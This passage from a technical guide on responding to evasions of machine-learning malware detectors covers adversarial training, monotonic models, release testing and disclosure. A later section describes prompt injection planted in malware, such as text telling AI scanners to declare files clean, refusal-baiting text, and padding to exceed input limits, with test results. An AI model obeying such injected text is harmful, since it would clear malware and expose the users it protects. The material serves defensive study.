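The quickest repair is to add the captured files to the training data, labelled as malicious, and retrain the model. The new model will usually catch those files but may miss the attacker's next ones. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017), researchers retrained a detector until it caught every sample from their attack tool. They then trained the tool against the new detector, and the tool's next samples got through. They did this ten times.

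*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) describes a similar test with a newer tool. A retrained detector caught all the captured samples, but only 0.29% of those the tool produced after training against that detector. The result depends on the attacker's tool. The same type of detector caught every sample from one rival tool, even after that tool had retrained.

Regular retraining can make some detectors harder to evade. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and then altered every malicious app that arrived over the next three years. Each month they labelled 400 apps, usually the ones the detector was least certain about, and used them to update it. The share of detected malware that could be altered to evade detection fell from 100% to 26% for one recent detector but stayed at 100% for an older linear one.

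Retraining goes wrong when the model learns to recognise the particular samples instead of the attacker's method. Suppose the vendor retrains on the 60 malicious files from the earlier search, all of which contain the same harmless text. The model may learn to treat this text as a sign of malware. The attacker can then switch to different text, while the 420 harmless files that matched the same pattern may start to score as malicious. The vendor can reduce both problems by adding two things to the training data: the 420 files, labelled as harmless, and unrelated malware altered with varied forms of the manipulation.

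Attackers may have supplied some of the captured files to poison the model, so the vendor should label files by what they do when they run and limit how many samples any one source can contribute.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training goes further than retraining on captured files, because the vendor generates its own attacks. In 2020 CERT/CC called it the only well-tested defence against this kind of manipulation. Its goal is usually written as a minimum over a maximum:

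min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

Here x is a training file, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x an attacker could make without breaking the program. L is a penalty that grows as the model's output f(x′; θ) gets further from the correct label. The inner step finds the altered version x′ with the highest penalty. The outer step adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty on those worst cases.

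Nobody can try every possible alteration, so an attack tool does the inner step, and the choice of tool makes a large difference. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened seven Android detectors against two tools. One tried varied combinations of changes, while the other always chose the change that lowered the score most.

After 15 rounds of training against the varied tool, that tool still got 9.9% of malware past the detectors on average, and the narrower tool got 16.3% past them. After training against the narrower tool instead, the rates were 62.4% for the varied tool and 35.6% for the narrower one. Training against the varied tool lowered the detectors' F1 score more at first. The average score in the first month was 80.4 out of 100 without hardening, 77.3 after the narrower training and 74.8 after the varied training.

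Even the better training protected mainly against the manipulations it included. When McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the available manipulations, attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while attackers who could use the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. A vendor that tested its repair only with the manipulations used in training would have found only the 8.7% rate.

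Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found a similar limit in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, which tested two very different attacks on a Windows detector. The first changed the model's input directly, without ensuring that a working program could produce it. The second rewrote working programs. Training against either attack greatly reduced its success, but training against the first did not reliably help against the second, and training against the second gave no protection against the first.

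More training against the same attack can also do more harm than good. The second attack succeeded 13% of the time against the original detector. Modest training reduced this to 5.1% and hardly affected detection of unaltered malware. More extensive training reduced it to 3.2%, but detection of unaltered malware fell by 32 to 44 percentage points, and each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of about 15 minutes.

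Vendors use adversarial training too. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) reports that adding generated attack samples to the training data raised detection from 80% to 90% in an experiment, at the same false positive rate. These are the company's own figures, and it did not state the false positive rate.

Routine updates can undo the protection. McFadden and colleagues tested hardened detectors over three years against an attack that did not change. Without updates, the attack almost never succeeded, but the detectors became inaccurate as apps changed. Monthly retraining on ordinary apps restored most of the accuracy but let the attack succeed 19.4% of the time. Adding altered samples to the monthly updates reduced that rate to 0.6%, with almost the same accuracy. A vendor therefore has to repeat the adversarial training with every update.

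### Removing or capping features

If attackers can easily change a feature, the vendor can stop using it, as Cylance did in part of its repair. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) automated the choice of features in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They compared altered Windows programs with the originals and kept only the features whose values the alterations never lowered.

The researchers tried eight attacks on malware that their models had detected. Before the removal, one model made of decision trees withstood all eight attacks for 75% of files, and afterwards it did so for 100%. Its accuracy score, where 1 means perfect ranking, fell from 0.975 to 0.938. Adversarial training kept the score at 0.976 but protected only about 95% of files. All eight attacks came from a single toolkit, so the repaired model may still fail against a new kind of alteration.

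Sometimes a combination of features is harder to manipulate than each feature alone. For example, if an attacker replaces one Windows function with another that does the same job, the count for the first falls and the count for the second rises, but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues built a neural network called ERDALT that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It was slightly more accurate than an ordinary neural network and withstood the attacks for 96% of files, compared with 82% for the ordinary network. The decision trees were more accurate than either network on unaltered files.

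Capping keeps a feature but limits how much it can influence the score. This prevents one piece of text from outweighing everything else, but an attacker may be able to add many small pieces. Herzog and colleagues tested SecSVM, an Android detector that spreads its weights across many features so that no single feature dominates. An attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could add up to 100 code fragments evaded it 100% of the time.

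Replacing features altogether with a network that reads a file's raw bytes is unlikely to help. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested 30 Windows detectors on the same data. Many of the networks matched the feature-based detectors for accuracy at first, but most were less reliable on newer files, manipulated files, or both.

### Kaspersky's experiment and checks on the input

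In 2021 the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked a neural network that it had built to resemble one in its own product. The company trained the network on about 300 million files and set its threshold so that the network wrongly flagged one harmless file in 100,000. At that threshold it detected about 60% of malware.

Kaspersky's researchers then changed the features in ways that an attacker could achieve by adding material to a program. With full knowledge of the model, they got about 89% of the detected malware past it. Attacks prepared on substitute models worked about as well. Skylight had found a single addition that got most files past Cylance, but the best general-purpose additions that Kaspersky's researchers found worked on only 25% to 30% of files.

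They also tried several defences, including distillation, which means training a second model to reproduce the scores of the first, and adding random material to files during training. Neither of these worked. The failure of random additions fits the min-max formula, because a random change is rarely the one that fools the model most.

A third defence checked for tampered inputs. The researchers scored each file several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and the scores of altered malware varied more than those of the originals. At one setting, the check detected 50% of the altered files but also flagged about 10% of the originals. Those originals were malware, so the result does not show how many harmless files the check would flag. If it also flagged 10% of harmless files, the company with two million files a day would get about 200,000 false alarms daily.

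Vendors also have to test such checks against attackers who know about them. CERT/CC warned that two other popular defences fail against such attackers. One cleans up the input before it reaches the model, and the other hides the information that shows an attacker which changes affect the score most. Kaspersky did not report a test in which the attacker tried to keep the scores steady. Using an input check to send files for further analysis is safer than relying on it alone to block them.

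Kaspersky attacked one model and did not test its whole product, which also uses behaviour monitoring, rules and human analysts. Later work by McFadden and colleagues suggests that training on deliberately harmful changes can succeed where training on random changes failed, although the protection is narrow. Kaspersky still describes manipulated inputs as harder to fix than ordinary software bugs. In 2021 its researchers also suggested using a kind of model that cannot rate an input as less suspicious when material is added to it.

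### Models in which additions cannot lower the score

In a monotonic malware model, the score never falls when the value of a feature rises. If x and x′ are two rows of features, and no value in x′ is lower than the matching value in x, then

x ≤ x′ implies score(x) ≤ score(x′)

Suppose an ordinary model gives a program 3 points for code that reads saved passwords and subtracts 2 points for each of two phrases common in harmless software. The product blocks programs that score 2 or more. A password stealer scores 3, so the product blocks it. If the attacker adds both phrases, the score falls to −1 and the program gets through. A monotonic model cannot subtract points for the phrases, so the score stays at 3.

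The same rule can cause false positives. A legitimate password manager also reads saved passwords, and the ordinary model may allow it because of the harmless phrases. The monotonic model has to ignore those phrases, so it either blocks the password manager or gives less weight to reading passwords, which lets more malware through. According to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), an early monotonic model lost 13% of its detection rate on newer files.

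The features must also behave in the right way. Gimenez and colleagues define a robust detector by considering every program P′ that an attacker can make from a program P:

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

Here φ turns a program into features, f computes the score, and τ is the threshold. A monotonic model meets this condition if the attacker's changes can never lower any feature. Adding items to a file never lowers a count of those items, but it can lower a proportion. For example, if 10% of a file's bytes are zeros, adding text without zeros lowers that percentage. EMBER's feature set includes such proportions, and on that set a monotonic version of the decision trees withstood the attacks 73.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the ordinary version.

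Herzog and colleagues designed an Android detector called MalSets to reduce the loss in accuracy. A network converts each of an app's features into 200 non-negative numbers. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the highest value among the app's features. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but cannot lower them. The last step combines the maximums using non-negative weights, so adding a feature cannot lower the final score either. MalSets can also use features that did not exist when it was trained, because it processes their names as text instead of looking them up in a fixed list.

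Herzog and colleagues compared four types of detector, with and without the monotonic rule, on unaltered apps. No attack in their tests got past any of the four monotonic versions.

| Type of detector | F1 score without the rule | F1 score with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

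The rule therefore lowered the MalSets design's score by almost ten points when there was no attack. When the researchers altered all malicious apps and updated the detectors every month, the version without the rule scored between 30.3 and 36.7, depending on the attack, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. But in the running example, only 100 of the 2,000 malicious files a day are evasive. If a vendor in that position replaced its ordinary model with a monotonic one, it would probably lose more detections than it gained.

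It makes more sense to run monotonic models alongside other models, as Microsoft does. Microsoft added monotonic models to its antivirus cloud service in late 2018. The following year, it reported that one of them protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that its other models had missed, but it did not publish the false positive rate. Microsoft acknowledged that the monotonic models detect less malware overall. It uses them for threats such as LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers signed with trusted certificates to make it look legitimate.

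Microsoft combines the verdicts of all its models. Any such combination can lose the monotonic model's protection if a low score from an ordinary model can outweigh a high score from the monotonic one. A vendor can avoid this by letting the monotonic model block a file by itself, but then all of that model's false positives reach customers.

The same idea works for records of what a program does while running. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) describes a model whose score can only rise as the log gets longer. Once suspicious activity pushes the score over the threshold, later harmless activity cannot bring it back down.

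None of these models stops an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious features themselves. Herzog and colleagues left such changes out of their tests. They also note that a monotonic model can still be trained on poisoned data.

### Combining several models

An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, may still catch an attacker who has fooled one of them. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) describes a system that scans each file with ten detectors chosen at random from a larger collection and blocks the file if any of them flags it. The paper estimates a 99.5% chance of catching a manipulated file.

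Under this rule, the detectors' false positives also add up. If ten detectors each wrongly block 0.01% of harmless files, and their mistakes are independent, the company in the running example would have about 2,000 false positives a day instead of 200.

A majority vote produces fewer false positives but gives less protection. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) found that a vote among three detectors substantially reduced the success of attacks aimed at one of them. But if the attacker has fooled one detector, both others must catch the file. If each does so 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the vote catches 81% of such files.

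Different detectors' mistakes are often correlated. In tests by McFadden and colleagues, altered apps that had fooled one Android detector also fooled another 43.3% of the time on average. The earlier 2021 and 2024 studies, by contrast, both found that manipulated malware seldom fooled detectors other than its target. Before relying on an ensemble, a vendor should measure how many of the confirmed evasions fool both models in each pair.

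### Testing before release

Before starting the repair, the team should set aside some attack files so that it can test the new model on files it was not trained on. Choosing them at random is not enough, because near-copies of the same file could end up in both the training and test sets. The team should keep some whole malware families and at least one variation of the manipulation out of the training data and include them in the test set. The experiment in which evasion rose from 8.7% to 91.3% shows how much it matters to test on an unseen variation.

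The number of held-out files matters too. If none of 40 gets through, the Wilson interval introduced earlier has an upper limit of almost 9% for the true bypass rate, compared with about 1.3% if none of 300 gets through.

A fair comparison also requires equal false positive rates, because a repaired model can appear stronger just by blocking more files. Li and colleagues set each model's threshold separately so that all the models had the same false positive rate on the same harmless files. They then tested the attacks only on malware that every model had detected before it was altered. This makes the attack results comparable but leaves out any malware that the repaired model no longer recognises, so they reported detection of unaltered malware separately.

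An update can lose old detections even when its average improves. In the running example, the old model catches 1,800 of the 1,900 malicious files a day that are not evasive. Suppose the repaired model catches 1,820. It may have gained 70 files and lost 50 that the old model caught. Researchers call the lost ones negative flips:

negative flip rate = files caught before but missed now / all files tested = 50 / 1,900 ≈ 2.6%

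*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) reports maximum regression rates of 3% to 6% for malware after updates. This loss of detection matters because attackers reuse old malware, sometimes with slight modifications that signatures miss.

Ghiani and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the new model during training when its output moved away from the old model's, with extra weight on files the old model had judged correctly. On one dataset, this lowered the rate of negative flips from 2.92% to 1.75%, but the overall detection rate fell from 84.9% to 81.3%. Retraining on all the old and new data worked better, with a negative flip rate of 0.54%, but this is difficult for antivirus vendors, which may have billions of files. Keeping a selection of old samples and including them in each update takes fewer resources. *MADAR*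 (2025) cites earlier research in which this approach, called replay, prevented forgetting in malware models better than the alternatives.

Old attack files also belong in the regression test. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that an update meant to make an image model harder to fool could allow some attacks that had previously failed to succeed.

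The vendor can take other release tests from Ponte and colleagues. Their benchmark measures accuracy at first use, accuracy on later files, resistance to increasingly large manipulations, and speed on ordinary hardware. It combines the four results into one score, which is convenient for ranking but less suitable for approving a release. High speed could offset poor resistance in the combined score, so a vendor should set a minimum for each measure. The vendor also needs a stricter limit on false positives, because the benchmark's usual 1% would mean about 20,000 a day in the running example.

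### Letting testers attack the repair

In an adaptive retest, testers who know how the repair works try to get round it. They should have the new model, or at least as much access to it as a real attacker could get, and enough time to change their approach when the first attempts fail. If the vendor removed one kind of text from the features, the testers should try other text and other features. If the vendor added an input check, they should look for manipulated files that get past both the check and the model.

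The testers should record how much effort each bypass takes, because a repair can be useful even if it can still be bypassed. Suppose the original method took one person an afternoon and worked on 75% of files. If the best new method takes three weeks and works on 5%, the vendor has made attacks much harder. If a tester finds an equally effective method the next morning, the vendor should not release the repair as a solution, though it may still be worth using as a stopgap.

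As in the earlier tests, the altered files must still do harm. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to use more than one attack tool, including at least one not used in the training.

### Releasing the new model in stages

A new model that does well in the laboratory may do worse on customers' files, so the vendor should first run it silently beside the old one. Both models score every file, but only the old model's scores determine what is blocked. Reviewers then examine the files on which the two disagree. If only the new model would block a file, it may have caught an evasion or produced a new false positive. If only the old model would, the new one may have lost a detection or corrected a mistake.

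Silent running can reveal problems that a small trial would miss. Suppose the new model would produce 300 false positives a day instead of 200. Across all two million files, the count typically varies by only about 14 by chance, so the increase is obvious. A trial on 1% of the machines would produce about three false positives a day instead of two, too small an increase to notice. However, silent running makes customers wait for the repair, so the narrow rule must stay in force.

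After that, the vendor can let the new model make decisions, starting with a staged rollout like the one CrowdStrike adopted after its outage. In the first stages, the vendor can look for crashes, slow scans, conflicts with other software and complaints about blocked files. The early group should include different kinds of customers, because a model that works well in offices may block specialised software in a hospital or factory.

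The vendor should decide in advance what will trigger a return to the old model. In the example, the trigger could be more than 400 false positives in a day, repeated crashes, or the loss of even one detection on a list of especially dangerous malware. The engineer on duty should be able to switch back without calling a meeting. Returning to the old model also brings back the blind spot, so the team should keep the narrow rule ready and test it with the old model. If the repair changed the features, the old parser has to stay available too.

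### When to close the incident

Catching the original sample is not enough to close the incident. A block on the file's hash or a model that had memorised the file would also catch it, but neither would stop the attacker from applying the same manipulation to another program. The vendor also needs evidence of whether the repair works against the method, what side effects it has and which customers have received it.

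| Condition for closing the vendor's incident | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The repair works on new examples of the method | The bypass rate on held-out files, with its interval, is below a limit set beforehand |
| Getting round the repair takes much more effort | Testers who know the repair have spent an agreed amount of time on it, and the vendor has recorded what they found |
| The update has not created serious new gaps | Negative flips and false positives stay within their limits during live use |
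| Customers have the repair | Version counts cover every edition of the product and machines that are often offline |
| The vendor has looked for earlier victims | It has searched stored files again with the new model and told the affected customers |
| Each stopgap has a future | The team has removed it, or has given it an owner and a new expiry date |

Responders can easily forget to search for earlier victims once the new model works. The retrospective search in the running example found 60 malicious files but probably missed some. The repaired model may recognise the missed files, and someone then has to investigate each machine they reached before the customer can close its own incident.

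Some vendors will not be able to meet all the conditions, for instance because testers keep finding new variations. Such a vendor can close the emergency and treat the remaining weakness as a known risk, with a named owner and a date for the next test. It should reopen the incident if a customer reports a related file that got through, or if a routine update pushes the bypass rate back above the limit. The vendor has to run the held-out attack files against every later version of the model to detect such a rise.

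## When the defence is a language model

EMBER2024's decision trees turn a file into numbers and add up a score. Some newer scanners instead give parts of the file to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ask it whether the file is dangerous. VirusTotal and Microsoft Defender offer this kind of analysis, and development teams use similar tools to check software packages before installing them. A language model can often explain what deliberately obscured code does, which a fixed rule cannot. It can also fail in ways that decision trees do not, and incident response has to allow for those failures.

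### How these scanners fail

Ordinary software extracts evidence from the file, such as its source code, readable text and the system functions it uses. The software adds this evidence to a prompt, after instructions to act as a malware analyst. The model writes an answer, which the software converts into a verdict. The attacker wrote much of the evidence, and the model cannot reliably distinguish its instructions from the file's contents.

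This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker tries to change what a language model does by placing text in material it reads. The attacker may include an instruction to report that the file is clean, or an innocent explanation for suspicious code. In the second case, the model can follow the defender's instructions and still reach the wrong conclusion. The text Skylight added affected Cylance's model only by changing the numbers it measured, whereas a language model responds to what the text means.

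The model may also refuse to answer. Many commercial models have guardrails, safety filters that cut off responses on subjects such as weapons. Text that sets off a guardrail can stop the analysis of the whole file. If the surrounding software treats a missing answer as a clean result, the attacker bypasses the defence without fooling the model.

A scanner that uses a language model can also miss malicious code in a long file, because the model can process only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once. If the limit is 200,000 tokens and a file contains 260,000, the scanner may drop the last 60,000, which may include the malicious code.

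Finally, the same file may get a different verdict on a second run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

### Attempts and one demonstrated success

In early June 2025 someone anonymously uploaded an apparently unfinished Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained text telling any AI model that read the code to drop its instructions and report no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) tested the code on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the text and continued their analysis. The researchers thought Skynet might be an experiment but could only guess at its author's motives.

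That December, Koi Security reported a malicious package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular programming tool, stole credentials, and contained an unused line with a message to the reader that the code was legitimate. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that line, and the company does not know whether the line fooled any other tool.

The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads of the package, which ordinary failures are enough to explain. An open-source security project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but the registry never removed the package, and vulnerability databases did not flag the later versions.

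More attempts followed in 2026. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a Mac backdoor, uploaded to VirusTotal in May, that the researchers link to North Korea. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as full disks, apparently meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS did not show that the messages work. VirusTotal's static engines still missed the file a month later, but probably not because of the messages, which target language models.

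On 8 June 2026 the security company Socket detected 37 malicious package files on PyPI, the public registry for Python, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*. The attackers had placed text aimed at AI scanners before the malware. StepSecurity, another security company, reported that the text instructed models to declare the package clean. Socket also found content likely to trigger safety filters. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical description according to which such text may derail poorly designed scanners, but ordinary detection methods still work.

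Zscaler lists a false clean verdict as "observed" in this case, but its evidence is the text inside the package. Zscaler does not name a scanner that returned such a verdict.

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports the one demonstrated success, from tests at the security company JFrog. The researchers took a malicious npm package from the same family, known as Shai-Hulud, whose opening text was meant to provoke a refusal. They gave the file to several models, which they accessed through chatbots, programming interfaces and a coding agent, or ran on their own computer.

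Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every time. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API, but the Gemini chatbot recognised the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the hostile text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the models had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the guardrails replaced their answers with a refusal, so a more capable model would not necessarily have helped. The tests did not involve a live scanner, so they do not show that the text got the package past anyone's defences.

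UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, tried the same approach against a target in Ukraine. Its malicious script included a comment asking for help that language models are trained to refuse. The security company ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* covered the finding on 31 August 2026, and ITmedia dates ESET's full report to 10 September.

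ESET infers that the group expected the target to use AI in its defences, but does not report that any scanner refused to analyse the script. UAC-0099 also checks for ordinary analysis tools, so the comment may have been just another precaution that took little effort. ESET also describes an npm package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would hit its input limit before it reached the malicious code.

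### How often altered files mislead the models

The 2025 test of Skynet covered two models and one crude message. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *ALIBI*. They added text to malicious programs that made the programs' suspicious features seem innocent, without changing the code that runs. They then used their own experimental scanner to have three models each classify every program once as malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign.

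Gemini 2.5 Pro detected only 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs before any were altered. The researchers used those 35 to compare the models and also tested 40 malicious Linux programs.

| Model | Altered Windows programs called benign | Altered Windows programs not called malicious | Altered Linux programs called benign | Altered Linux programs not called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
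| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Gemini's rate of 86% on Windows programs has a Wilson interval of about 71% to 94%. For the other two models, zero out of 35 is compatible with a true rate as high as almost 10%.

The figures of 25 and 15 may overstate the effect of the added text. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, so the other models may have rated some of them only suspicious before the text was added. The text also lowered the average confidence that GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 reported when they still called a program malicious, a drop that a log of verdicts alone would not show.

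Crude commands to override the scanner's instructions did not cause Gemini to label any of the 35 programs benign. Most of the known cases relied on commands or attempts to provoke a refusal. The 86% rate therefore shows what a careful attacker might achieve against one model, but it is weak evidence of how often existing attacks work. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use in mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

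Choi and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned Gemini to treat everything in the file as under the attacker's control and to verify any claims. Gemini called 29 of the 35 programs benign in a new run without the warning, and 15 with it. A warning is a useful stopgap because a vendor can change a prompt in minutes, but Gemini still called 43% of the programs benign. The test contained only malicious programs, so it does not show how many harmless ones the stricter prompt would wrongly flag.

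### When the scanner gives no complete answer

The surrounding software controls what happens after a model refuses to analyse a file, so engineers can close one gap without changing the model. Zscaler recommends escalating every refusal rather than clearing the file. Cohen would send the file to ordinary analysis tools, a sandbox (an isolated machine where it can run safely) or a person.

Timeouts and truncated scans need the same treatment. Truncation is easier to overlook because the model may return a normal-looking verdict on the part it read. The software should therefore compare the amount of text the model received with the amount in the file and raise an alert if anything is missing.

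Reviewing these alerts takes time. Suppose a company checks 5,000 packages a day, almost all harmless, and 1% of the scans end without a complete answer. At five minutes each, the 50 resulting alerts would take a little over four hours to review. Running the packages in a sandbox first would leave fewer for people to check. ESET warns that attackers could push cases into human review to exploit the delay, so the product should keep each package blocked until someone has made a decision.

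The team can also search retrospectively for the wording used to manipulate a scanner. Some matches will be harmless, because security researchers and developers of AI tools keep examples of such text in their projects.

### Replaying a file 20 times

A single replay can confirm the score of a decision-tree model but not the behaviour of a language model. Suppose a malicious package got through, and the team runs it through the same scanner 20 times. The scanner blocks it 12 times, calls it harmless five times and refuses to answer three times. If the product lets files through after a refusal, then

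failure rate = (5 + 3) / 20 = 40%

The Wilson interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If engineers change the system so that a refusal blocks the file, only the five wrong verdicts count, and the rate falls to 25%, with an interval of about 11% to 47%. The team should report wrong verdicts and refusals separately because they need different fixes.

With a failure rate of 40%, the model would block the package in a single replay 60% of the time. An analyst who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the vendor had already fixed the problem. Even after 20 correct verdicts in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 16%.

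An attacker can also try more than once. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five submissions gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ ≈ 92%

Remembering which files it has blocked lets the product prevent this, but only for exact copies.

Next, the team removes the hostile text and runs the package through the model another 20 times. Suppose it now gets through once instead of eight times. If the text made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise only about one time in fifty, so the text is probably responsible. If the package still got through about eight times, that would suggest an ordinary miss.

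To measure how well the method works on unrelated malware, the team has to choose how many files to test and how many times to test each one. With 200 runs, it will usually learn more about the method by testing 40 files five times each than by testing ten files 20 times each.

### Keeping a record that someone can replay

To replay a language model's verdict, the team needs the input and the exact model version, as well as the complete prompt (including the vendor's hidden instructions), the settings that control randomness, the model's full answer, and a record of how much of the file the model read. The team should restrict access to the prompt, because an attacker who has it can test files against a copy of the scanner.

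The team should also record how the scanner reached the model, because Gemini blocked JFrog's file through one route and analysed it through another. Cohen expects such results to change as companies adjust their guardrails, so the team should run its replays soon after the incident.

Many scanner vendors rent their language model from another company, so incident response involves that company too. The model provider can change the model or its guardrails but may know nothing about the scanner. The vendor controls the prompt and decides how the scanner treats a refusal, but may not be able to keep an old model version running. The vendor's contract should require the provider to give notice of model changes, so that the vendor can test the new version on its stored attack files before customers depend on it.

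### Letting no single model clear a file

ESET advises against letting any one language model declare code safe on its own. In the test by Choi and colleagues, a scanner that relied on Gemini alone would have cleared 30 of the 35 altered Windows programs, while one that required a benign verdict from all three models would have cleared none. Requiring all three to agree would protect less well against an attacker who prepared text for each of them, and it would also hold up any harmless file that at least one model flagged.

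Ordinary checks do not depend on how a model interprets the text. JFrog's package, for example, supposedly contained only definitions for programmers but ran code automatically during installation, which a simple rule can catch. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice-president for AI, told Help Net Security that some of these other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

Software can also check facts before the model sees them. A valid digital signature is much better evidence of who published a program than text inside the program that names a well-known company. Choi and colleagues recommend telling the model which claims the software has verified, which it has not, and which the evidence contradicts.

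Other layers can fail on the same files. In that study, Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original Windows programs but missed ten of those 39 after the alteration, probably because the added material changed the properties it measures. A language model's benign verdict should therefore never cancel another layer's detection, although it is reasonable to hold a file for review if the language model classifies it as malicious.

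### Protecting the investigators' own AI tools

Investigators increasingly use language models to read suspicious code, so the text that misled the scanner may mislead those models too. The fake messages in the Mac backdoor target this kind of tool. SentinelLABS advises developers of such tools to treat everything in a sample as hostile input and to be prepared to withhold it from the model entirely.

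A misled assistant is more dangerous if it can act. Check Point Research notes that some analysis tools let the model run commands on a computer, and made sure its own model could do no damage before giving it the Skynet malware. An assistant that examines malware should run on an isolated machine, without passwords or access to the company's network. It should not be able to release quarantined files, change block lists or close a case.

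Opening the evidence can also be risky. Zscaler reported that in June 2026 attackers added configuration files to a software project, and that these files could run malicious code as soon as a developer opened the project in certain AI coding tools. Investigators should first look at such a project in a plain text viewer on an isolated machine.

Hostile text can also spread through the investigation's own documents. An assistant may copy it into a summary, which another model then reads to write the incident report. The team should label extracts from the sample as untrusted and keep them separate from its own notes. Before the team reconnects a machine because an AI tool found nothing wrong, someone should check that the tool finished its analysis and compare its main findings with the original file.

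## Disclosing and reporting a bypass

A vendor's other customers are exposed to the same bypass, and most can protect themselves only if someone tells them about it. But a public warning also reaches attackers, and the vendor may need weeks to repair the model. Whoever knows about the bypass has to decide whom to tell first and how much to publish before the repair is ready.

### Whom to tell first

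Whoever finds a bypass should normally tell the vendor first, because only the vendor can protect all its customers at once. A customer who discovers the bypass during an intrusion should report it the same day, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

A coordinating body is a better contact than the vendor if the vendor does not answer or several vendors' products share the weakness. In January 2026 CERT/CC notified 29 vendors about a malformed archive that many antivirus scanners could not read, eight weeks before it published anything. According to CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), only Cisco supplied a statement.

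Researchers who study attacks on models often publish without warning anyone. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) called this the "zero notification paradigm" in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, and expected it to clash with the security industry's habit of giving vendors time to prepare a fix. Publishing without notice does little harm when a paper describes a general property of an algorithm, since there may be no vendor to warn. It is much harder to justify when the publication names a product, as Skylight's post about Cylance did.

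### How much to publish, and when

Someone who finds a bypass can usually describe the type of manipulation without supplying the material used. For example, they can report that added text lowers a file's score, so that other vendors can test their own models, but withhold the text itself because anyone could use it. The description should also give the versions and settings tested, the number of files, and whether the altered files still worked.

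Lohn and Hoffman favour releasing more working demonstrations of attacks. In a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they point out that vendors often tailor models to each user, so a customer may have to try an attack to find out whether it works on their copy. They also consider demonstrations less useful to attackers than ordinary exploits, because attacks on models tend to be brittle and often fail.

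Neither argument fits antivirus software well. Many customers run the same model, and the text Skylight added got most of its test files past detection. For such a product, whoever finds a bypass should give the demonstration to the vendor privately, and the vendor should give customers a version number they can check.

When to publish a bypass depends mainly on whether attackers already use it. If they don't, a public description can wait until most customers have some protection, provided the finder sets a publication date so that the vendor cannot delay indefinitely. If attackers are already using it, customers need advice immediately, even if there is no fix yet. Once a rule in the vendor's cloud blocks the known files, secrecy has little benefit, because attackers who test their files will soon notice the block.

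### What customers need

Lohn and Hoffman also argue that disclosures should inform users and not just vendors, and should emphasise workarounds over patches, since a patch for a model often closes only part of the gap. The first notice to customers can be short. For the bypass in the running example, it might read:

> Versions 5.1 to 5.4 of our business and home products fail to block some malicious programs that attackers have altered. Attackers are using this method now. A cloud rule blocks the files we know about but does not protect machines that are offline. We recommend setting behaviour monitoring to block threats. If you suspect an intrusion, a clean scan from our product is not enough to rule it out. We expect to release a repaired model in version 5.5 in two weeks. We are searching our records and will contact customers who received one of these files.

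Nothing in this notice would help an attacker reproduce the method. Cylance's first statements lacked most of this information. If the vendor does not plan to fix older versions, it should say so in the notice, because customers using those versions have to upgrade or add another defence.

### Whether an evasion is a vulnerability

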